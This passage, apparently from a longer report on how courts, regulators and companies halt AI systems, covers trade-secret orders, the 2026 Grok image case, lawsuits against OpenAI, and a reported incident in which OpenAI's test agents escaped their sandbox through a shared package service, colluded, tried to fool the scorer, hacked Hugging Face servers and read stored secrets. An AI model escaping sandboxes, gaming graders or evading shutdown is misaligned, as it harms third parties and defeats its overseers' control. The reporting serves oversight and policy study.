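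Apple and OpenAI disagree over this kind of checking. In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI of stealing hardware trade secrets (Herrera 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*). According to 9to5Mac, Apple then offered not to seek a preliminary injunction if OpenAI met five requests. OpenAI agreed to stop accessing, using or disclosing the information and to preserve evidence. The companies couldn't agree on forensic inspections or on a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's material.

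OpenAI's three promises are of little use to Apple if nobody can check them. But the inspections Apple wanted covered email, cloud storage and work chats, which few companies would willingly open to a competitor. A neutral expert who reports only on the disputed files would reduce that problem, but could search only the systems OpenAI discloses.

Deleting the files doesn't remove what someone has learned or built from them. If a rival uses stolen code to train its own model more efficiently, it keeps the improvement after the code is deleted. Beck Reed Riden argues that outsiders can hardly prove this, since developers can't fully explain how their own models work. Judges have sometimes inferred such use from how quickly a company developed its technology. In 2019 the self-driving company WeRide won an injunction against a rival that had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after WeRide's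 former hardware chief left. An expert had told the court that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. A sudden improvement is weaker evidence against an AI company, because AI companies release new capabilities so often.

A carefully worded order can cover tools built from stolen material as well as the material itself. In 2026 Capconvert, a marketing agency, obtained a restraining order that barred a former employee, Benjamin Brown, from using any AI agent developed, trained or prompted with its information. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Brown told his agent to stop working and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept using the data, which he blamed on a background process. In July a magistrate judge found that he had still broken the order, because he was responsible for not using such agents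 at all. The judge might have been more lenient if Brown had consulted a technical expert, but nothing in the record suggested that he had.

### Orders that cross borders

Li lived in California, where a court could fine or jail him for disobeying an order. A court cannot do that to an anonymous torrent user on another continent, so courts sometimes give orders to the internet companies that help people find or download the material.

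The leading example began in Canada, where Equustek, a maker of industrial networking equipment, accused a distributor called Datalink of using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its listings to new pages. In June 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017.

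Google then went to a federal court in California, where Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States that November. He held that American law protected Google from liability for showing other people's content. The order stayed in force in Canada.

The European Union's highest court took a narrower approach in *Google v. CNIL* in 2019. The CNIL, France's privacy regulator, had fined Google for refusing to remove search results about individuals from every version of its site. The court held that EU law required removal only across the EU, though national authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The two rulings are compatible because the Canadian court used its own power to stop a specific wrongdoer, while the European court decided how far a privacy law extended.

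An order against a website that stores weights does more than an order against a search engine, because it removes the file, not just the link. When GitHub disables a repository, people in every country lose access to that copy. But three years passed between the worldwide order in Equustek and the Supreme Court's ruling, and a file host in a country that ignores such an order can keep the weights online indefinitely.

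### Weights that a developer publishes on purpose

When a developer publishes its own weights, it gives up the secrecy that trade-secret law requires. Many open licences also can't be withdrawn. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for instance, describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable.

A later order can make the developer take down its official copy, stop issuing updates and stop helping customers run the model. It can also bar companies within the court's jurisdiction from selling services based on the model. But it can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, but the same model remained available there from another account.

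China's commerce ministry accepted this limit in the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies but exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, much as American export rules exempt most published technology, so the government has to act before publication. The exemption also gives a developer that expects a refusal some reason to publish early, although exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

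### Hosting sites and rented computers

Some control remains after model weights are copied, because people still need somewhere to find them and hardware to run them on. Websites that host models can remove copies, and a cloud company can suspend a customer on little more than a day's notice, as Amazon did with Parler. A stolen model may lose much of its value within a year as published models catch up, so an order that keeps it off the main websites and clouds for six months could prevent a good deal of harm.

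This works best against a business. A company that wants to offer a stolen model to millions of people needs thousands of processors, a payment system and advertising, and it can't easily hide any of them.

A small group needs far less. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight processors of 141 gigabytes each (1,128 gigabytes in total). At $2 an hour per processor, the server costs $16 an hour to rent. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what customers run, and the group can encrypt the weights before uploading them. Comparing files against a list of known stolen weights would catch exact copies, but a little extra training changes the weights enough to defeat a simple match. If the group buys its own server, only controls built into the processors, such as licences that expire, could stop it remotely.

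## The Hugging Face intrusion and the record of 1,213 AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The models were running on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment, which a developer cannot do when someone runs stolen weights on their own server. But OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion, and Hugging Face ended it before learning whose agents they were.

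### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and get online.

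The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published their own findings the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

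Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR read the agents' reasoning and found that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems.

| Date, 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days from the first breach of a Hugging Face server |
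|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test run need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over the package service and shuts it down | 6 before |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents get online through the rebuilt service | 3 before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face server | 0 |
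| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems | 8 |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the attack had ended.

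Hugging Face was much quicker, though it also missed warnings. Its security systems had produced several, but nobody rated them serious enough or connected them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The attack ended on 13 July, when the company's security team cut off network access. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this was two days after Hugging Face detected the intruder. The agents had got in early on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

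Hugging Face's analysts first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. The team then did in hours what would usually take days. In June, American officials had pressed Anthropic for stricter safeguards on Fable 5, and such safeguards can also block legitimate investigators.

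### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI could have stopped the tests two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The 27 June alert led its staff to a test using ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The agents in that test were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff had a correct account of what was happening but advised that stopping wasn't required. Another team had already seen an agent get onto the internet without permission around 26 May.

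On 5 July OpenAI shut down the package service, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known holes closed. The new version went online at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents in the next round of tests got through it to the internet 46 hours and 50 minutes later, using a flaw nobody had known about. The senior staff in charge of incident response had let the tests resume after the repair because they hadn't grasped that the agents were cooperating.

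OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow, even though it controlled every machine involved. It began to stop the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They got in partly by using material that agents had left behind in the earlier attack.

A complete halt took ten more days. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

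OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under that rule the tests would probably have stopped on 27 June, because the staff knew the alarm was real. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff received the June alert too and let the tests continue.

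Nobody outside OpenAI has checked why. METR took no payment, and its small team, which included a Redwood researcher, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded its own response, and could remove anything not already public. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents.

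### What a court or regulator could have done

Until 16 July, almost nobody outside Hugging Face knew about the attack. Hugging Face could have sought a court order, since judges sometimes grant them against unidentified people. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown*, for example, an English judge barred unnamed defendants from spreading private photographs taken from a lost phone. But such an order works only if it reaches someone who can carry it out, and OpenAI, the only company that could have stopped all the agents, did not know it was involved.

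A judge would also have been too slow. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. The court in xAI's case against its former engineer took five days to grant a restraining order, which is fast. If Hugging Face had sued on the day of the breach and the court had moved as quickly, the order would have come on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Perez argues more generally that quicker judges can't remove the time needed to detect a threat and find a way to stop it.

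The agents were also working through other companies' services, including a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. A host can normally suspend a customer's account under its contract, so an email from Hugging Face might have closed that route faster than a court order. Closing it probably wouldn't have ended the attack, because the agents had several other routes.

Regulators had few legal powers to use. Perez finds no federal law that specifies who may order an AI system halted. The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) notes that nothing required companies to keep a means of shutting their systems off, which the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, is meant to change. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic shows how fast an agency can act with a power created for another purpose, in this case export controls. But those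 controls restrict transfers abroad and to foreigners. A similar letter might have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the research model, but it probably could not have stopped American staff from testing it in the United States.

An official could have helped more by comparing what the two companies knew. When they talked on 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. The companies had been in touch three days earlier, but only because OpenAI, as a customer, was asking whether its own data was safe. An agency that received incident reports from both might have made the connection sooner, but it would have needed OpenAI to report the alert of 27 June, which the company's staff hadn't thought serious enough to stop a test.

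After the disclosure, a court or agency could usefully have ordered an outside check that every copy of the research models had been shut down. OpenAI found another version on 29 July, which suggests that its first list was incomplete.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its author's control. But Robert Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI says it never intended its agents to leave the sandbox, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent. A charge might make other laboratories more careful, but it wouldn't have prevented what happened in July.

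### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The AI Incident Database, maintained by a nonprofit, collects public reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Perez used its May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, to find out how often anyone stops the AI system involved, and who does it. He used 80 incidents to develop his classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

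Two classifiers will sometimes agree by luck, especially when most cases belong in one category. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The third column below is derived from the second and fourth.

| Question | Actual agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
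|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 83% | 0.47 |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 63% | 0.46 |
| Could anything have stopped it? | 60% | 41% | 0.32 |

The answers about what did happen are therefore more reliable than those about what could have happened. Perez settled the models' disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He wrote those rules after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents, so they weren't entirely independent of the data. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed, and changed five.

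In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system.

| What happened | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 2.6% |

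Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, is a typical private decision. A California agency suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims, such as breach of contract. Most of the disputes between companies in earlier sections belong to the group based on private claims.

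The 80% figure can mislead, because Perez counts something as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. The figure therefore combines systems that caused harm for years with accidents that left nothing to interrupt. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop, as does a fatal crash that is over in a second.

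The database also depends on public reports, and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely makes the news. The true share of dangerous systems that someone stops in time is probably higher than 20%, though nobody knows by how much. The figures are better evidence of who stops these systems, but they still overrepresent stops that the public can see, such as court orders, compared with an engineer ending a faulty program at work.

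### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez then asked what a stop would have required in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, he judged that someone could have stopped the system. In the other 632, he judged that a stop was possible in principle but that legal or institutional authority was lacking in 506 and technology in 126. He classed none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop.

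These groups are hard to separate. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but courts went on using it. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a challenge to COMPAS in 2016, it arguably had the authority to stop judges from using the program in sentencing, but it chose to allow it, with some cautions.

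The result also depends on how Perez classified AI-generated content. He told the models to treat harm from deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing are a legal duty on platforms and a remedy for victims that works across borders. He also recorded that no reliable technology exists to screen out such material before people post it, so another researcher could call many of these cases technical. He attributed 236 informational harms to missing authority, and reclassifying 190 cases as technical would make the two totals equal, at 316 each.

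His choice has some merit. Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, which they can do without screening everything in advance. But an image may have spread widely by then. Perez's results hold when he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed, but that is a weak test of this rule because both models were following it.

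His overall split reverses when the harm is physical or the system is an agent.

| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that is not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
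| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The speed of the harm explains much of this. A biased scoring program does its damage over months, so an order that takes weeks can still prevent most of it. When a car is about to hit someone, only a device inside the car can act in time. Faster courts would help most with slow harms. Not every physical case fits this pattern, because 18 of the 51 technical gaps in those cases involve chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

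Perez did not register this comparison in advance. The models also agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it. He found that agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents and simple tools in 18%. That difference remained when he allowed for the type of harm, but it depends on the same uncertain autonomy labels.

Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, eight involve robots, six involve software agents and one involves another kind of system, so they provide little evidence about agents like OpenAI's. The database's May version predates the July intrusion. Under Perez's categories, the June test run would probably count as one that someone could have stopped but didn't, because OpenAI had the authority to stop it and the machines were its own. By July OpenAI also lacked the technology, because the sandbox had failed and the company had no reliable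 way to find and halt every related test at once.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

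## Regulators and courts asked to halt a model: Grok, OpenAI and the frontier developers

The attack on Hugging Face was over before the public heard of it, but people could see the harm from xAI's model Grok as it happened, because Grok's pictures appeared on the social network X. Regulators in several countries knew what was wrong within days, but few could stop it themselves.

### Grok's image tool, January 2026

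In late December 2025 X began letting its users ask Grok to edit any picture on the site. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Grok made approximately 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to an estimate quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). That is about 190 images a minute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based the estimate on a sample. The estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, so it is higher than the number of images that would break most laws.

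| Date, 2026 | What the company did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits image editing on its site to paying subscribers | |
| 10 January | | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
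| 16 January | | California's attorney general sends xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
| 23 January | | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 1 February | | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions |

Indonesia and Malaysia moved fastest because their communications regulators can have a service blocked without a court order. But a block only keeps people in that country from using Grok, so a user abroad can still make a picture of someone who lives there.

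Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it needs a court order to make internet providers block a service. The European Commission can impose interim measures itself in urgent cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X announced its wider restrictions two days after Ofcom's announcement and 12 days before the Commission opened its case. Official pressure was probably part of the reason, given the timing. X also faced public anger and worried advertisers, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

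### Removal within 48 hours

A regulator that must gather evidence and hear the company's answer will rarely finish in a week. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, instead sets the platform's duty in advance. Since 19 May 2026, a site or app that mainly carries its users' posts has had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

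The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, signs the request, identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the person didn't consent to its publication. Nobody has to sue, and no official has to look at the picture first. If a platform doesn't comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can penalise it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process is quicker than a lawsuit, but it gives the person who posted the picture fewer rights than the copyright procedure Meta used against copies of LLaMA. Under the copyright procedure, a user can object and may get the material back. The Act has no such step, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Digital-rights groups warned that people would use it to remove pictures they merely disliked. For most intimate images that risk is acceptable, because mistakenly removing a picture does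 far less damage than mistakenly refusing to remove one. The risk is harder to justify when the picture is satire or news.

The act also deals with one image at a time. At the estimated January rate, Grok would have made about 545,000 more images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. The victim has to find the image before the 48 hours can begin, and the removal duty doesn't require an AI company to change the tool that made it.

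### Minnesota's ban and xAI's late lawsuit

Minnesota's House File 1606 targets the tool itself, banning AI technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" missing from the original image, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. State lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1. It was enacted on 7 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August.

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, 81 days after enactment. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. Its complaint, which MPR News (2026) quotes, granted that the state "likely has a compelling interest" in stopping people from making and spreading nudes of others without consent. But xAI argued that the law also punished a great deal of protected speech, and it included satirical pictures of President Trump and Musk to make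 the point. Fortune (2026) reported two more of its objections. The law has no exemption for a company that tries in good faith to prevent such images, and it covers pictures that the person shown agreed to or even made.

xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 of these images would owe $50 billion in penalties, TechSpot reported. At the January rate, Grok's users would have made 100,000 images in under nine hours, though far from all of them would have counted as nudification.

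The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied in its brief that because xAI had chosen to challenge the whole law instead of particular uses of it, xAI had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed the constitutional ones. The office also argued that xAI had effectively conceded that many applications were valid.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the restraining order on 31 July, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that xAI's delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had asked both sides to agree on how to keep things as they were while he considered the case, but they couldn't, so he set a hearing for 19 August. On 4 September he refused the injunction too, reasoning that a company that feared irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly" and that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He left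 the First Amendment question undecided, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted. xAI appealed the same day.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had already taken this view of delay in February 2026. Mary Franson, a state legislator, had challenged a 2023 Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, but waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. The court held that the wait undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Frank applied the same reasoning to a wait of under three months.

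That seems strict, because xAI sued before the law could hurt it, and a constitutional challenge takes time to prepare. But Frank needed 37 days from the motion to his final ruling, even on a fast schedule. If xAI had filed by 24 June, the same 37 days would have given it a ruling by 31 July, the day before the law took effect, and it would still have had almost seven weeks to write its papers. Instead, it filed three days before the deadline and asked the judge to block a law passed almost unanimously when he had hardly any time to read the arguments.

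Anthropic had sued ten days after the government announced its bans, and Judge Rita Lin treated a likely violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself. xAI also claimed a constitutional violation, but Frank inferred from its delay that the harm couldn't be urgent. The weakness of his approach is that a law may be unconstitutional however long someone waits to challenge it.

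*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. The state got this result without asking a judge for anything. Once a law takes effect, a company has to comply while it waits for the court, whereas a company whose conduct no statute clearly forbids continues until a judge orders it to stop.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

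Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit had ten counts, including negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

The parties then spent weeks disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because Florida's complaint mentioned a federal law on children's privacy. On 10 July the state asked the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). By late September Florida was again filing in Highlands County.

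After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a group of states sent a letter demanding that it immediately stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office also announced a subpoena for documents. OpenAI had begun stopping those tests on 19 July, before it disclosed its part in the attack, so the demand mattered mainly as a warning against restarting them. Such a letter has no legal force until a state goes to court.

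Florida took that step on 28 September, when it asked for a temporary injunction, the state's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state wants an order that OpenAI must:

- develop no new models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
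- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- stop ChatGPT from imitating a human, for instance by using the first person, and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

Florida bases its first request on "public nuisance" laws, which let a state act against conduct that harms the public at large, such as polluting a river. Its lawyers called OpenAI the greatest public nuisance "ever created by the hand of man", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). They cited the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to get into American and Australian government websites. They also quoted people in the industry, including 1,300 AI employees whose open letter favoured enforced slowdowns if necessary.

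Uthmeier's cleverest argument is that OpenAI has asked for this. Altman had spoken publicly about slowing down, and Uthmeier invited him to join the request. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wanted rules for the entire industry and "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The distinction is reasonable, because a company can favour a limit that also binds its rivals and still oppose one that lets them overtake it.

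OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models, saying that it would resume only with more safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which a spokesperson said the pause came after Florida's filing. That filing must be the June lawsuit, because on the day of the September motion Walker and Lotz described the pause as already announced. So the motion didn't cause the pause, though the earlier lawsuit may have contributed.

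Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November, 45 days after the state filed it, whereas Frank had decided xAI's request in 37 days. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, and the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco for a much broader order. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued with the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want the judge to prohibit two things:

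- developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best on the day they sued
- letting AI systems carry out or direct, on their own, research into more capable ones

The groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny reports that they list five practices as unlawful: AI systems that improve themselves, the pursuit of AI at least as capable as humans, the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, the release of systems that hack other people's computers, and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

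A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The groups argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, so the groups have a fair chance of meeting this requirement. It will be harder for them to show that building a more capable model is itself unlawful, because no statute plainly forbids it.

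None of the companies had filed an answer by 13 November, and no judge had ruled. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a White House accord on 29 September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or sanction. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites CBS News, another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of the opposite, illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company that fears both kinds of suit might privately prefer a court order, because nobody could blame it for obeying one.

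### Proving that harm is close

Federal judges require a plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely, and state courts apply their own tests. Florida judges look for a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, the lack of another adequate remedy and a benefit to the public. They often presume irreparable harm when the government is enforcing its own laws, which should help Uthmeier on children's data. California judges weigh the strength of the case and the harm together, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

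On either test, a plaintiff now has stronger evidence against OpenAI than a year earlier, because its agents have broken into other organisations' systems. But according to Walker and Lotz, most of the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating aren't known to have caused real-world harm so far. Florida's lawyers wrote that an agent hadn't shut down a power grid "yet". That possibility may be a good reason to worry, but a judge has to decide how likely it is and how soon it might happen.

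Warnings from the companies' own leaders don't settle this. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". These statements make it hard for either man to call the fear absurd, but they are weak proof of urgency, since one is eleven years old and the other gives no date. Paul Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026 is more useful to a plaintiff, because he saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A judge could still find that a meaningful risk falls short of a likely harm.

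OpenAI can also argue that Florida waited too long. Florida asked for the injunction 119 days after it sued and 69 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Frank held a wait of about 83 days against xAI. Florida has a better excuse than xAI did, because it relies partly on news reports from the four days before its request. A judge might also be less likely to fault a state for delay when the danger is to the public rather than to its own business.

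The training pause helps OpenAI in the short run, since a judge has less reason to immediately forbid what the company has already stopped. But OpenAI alone decides when to resume. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant can't end a case just by stopping the conduct, though the plaintiff must show a real danger that it will start again. Florida can easily show that training will resume, since OpenAI has announced that it intends to do so. Florida would still have to prove that the new safeguards won't be enough, before anyone outside OpenAI has seen them.

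A temporary restraining order would be an even worse fit, because it normally lasts two weeks, which is too short to settle whether a language model is safe. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident described asking a federal court for such an order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety measures.

### Writing an order that a company can follow

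An injunction has to state clearly what a company may not do, or a judge can't punish a breach. The requests about ChatGPT's manner are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can read its answers and see whether it writes "I". An order to keep minors off the service is also clear, though OpenAI would have to check adults' ages to obey it.

The request about new models leaves more for the judge to decide. Florida wants guardrails that a third party has approved, and the judge would have to choose the third party and the standard, or appoint an expert to choose them. But OpenAI trains its models outside Florida for customers all over the world, and it would surely argue that one county court shouldn't decide for all of them. Florida's strongest claim is to an order covering what Floridians use.

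The nonprofits' cap on capability is harder still to apply. If a company builds a model that writes better code than its predecessor but gives worse medical advice, the two sides could argue for weeks about whether it is more capable. A change made for safety might also raise a model's scores, and the order would then forbid it. The ban on autonomous research is also unclear in some cases. If an engineer tells an AI agent to run fifty training experiments overnight and follow up the best, it isn't obvious whether the engineer or the agent directed the research.

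A judge could narrow both prohibitions, for example by limiting the computing power of a training run or requiring a person to approve each run. Someone would then have to check compliance inside five companies, because outsiders can't see what a company is training. The order also wouldn't bind developers that aren't parties to the case.

If the four nonprofits won a preliminary injunction in California, they would have to put up security, as they would in federal court, whereas a Florida judge can excuse the state from doing so. Five of the world's richest companies would ask for far more security than the billion dollars Perplexity sought over one browser. The nonprofits could not afford even a small fraction of the companies' losses from a halt.

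## Finance: trading halts, kill switches and stays on ending contracts

A judge hearing Florida's motion against OpenAI has to decide how likely the harm is before stopping anything. Stock markets move too quickly for that, so brokers and exchanges set many of their stops in advance. On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American broker Knight Capital malfunctioned for about 45 minutes with no working stop, and the company lost more than $460 million.

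### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

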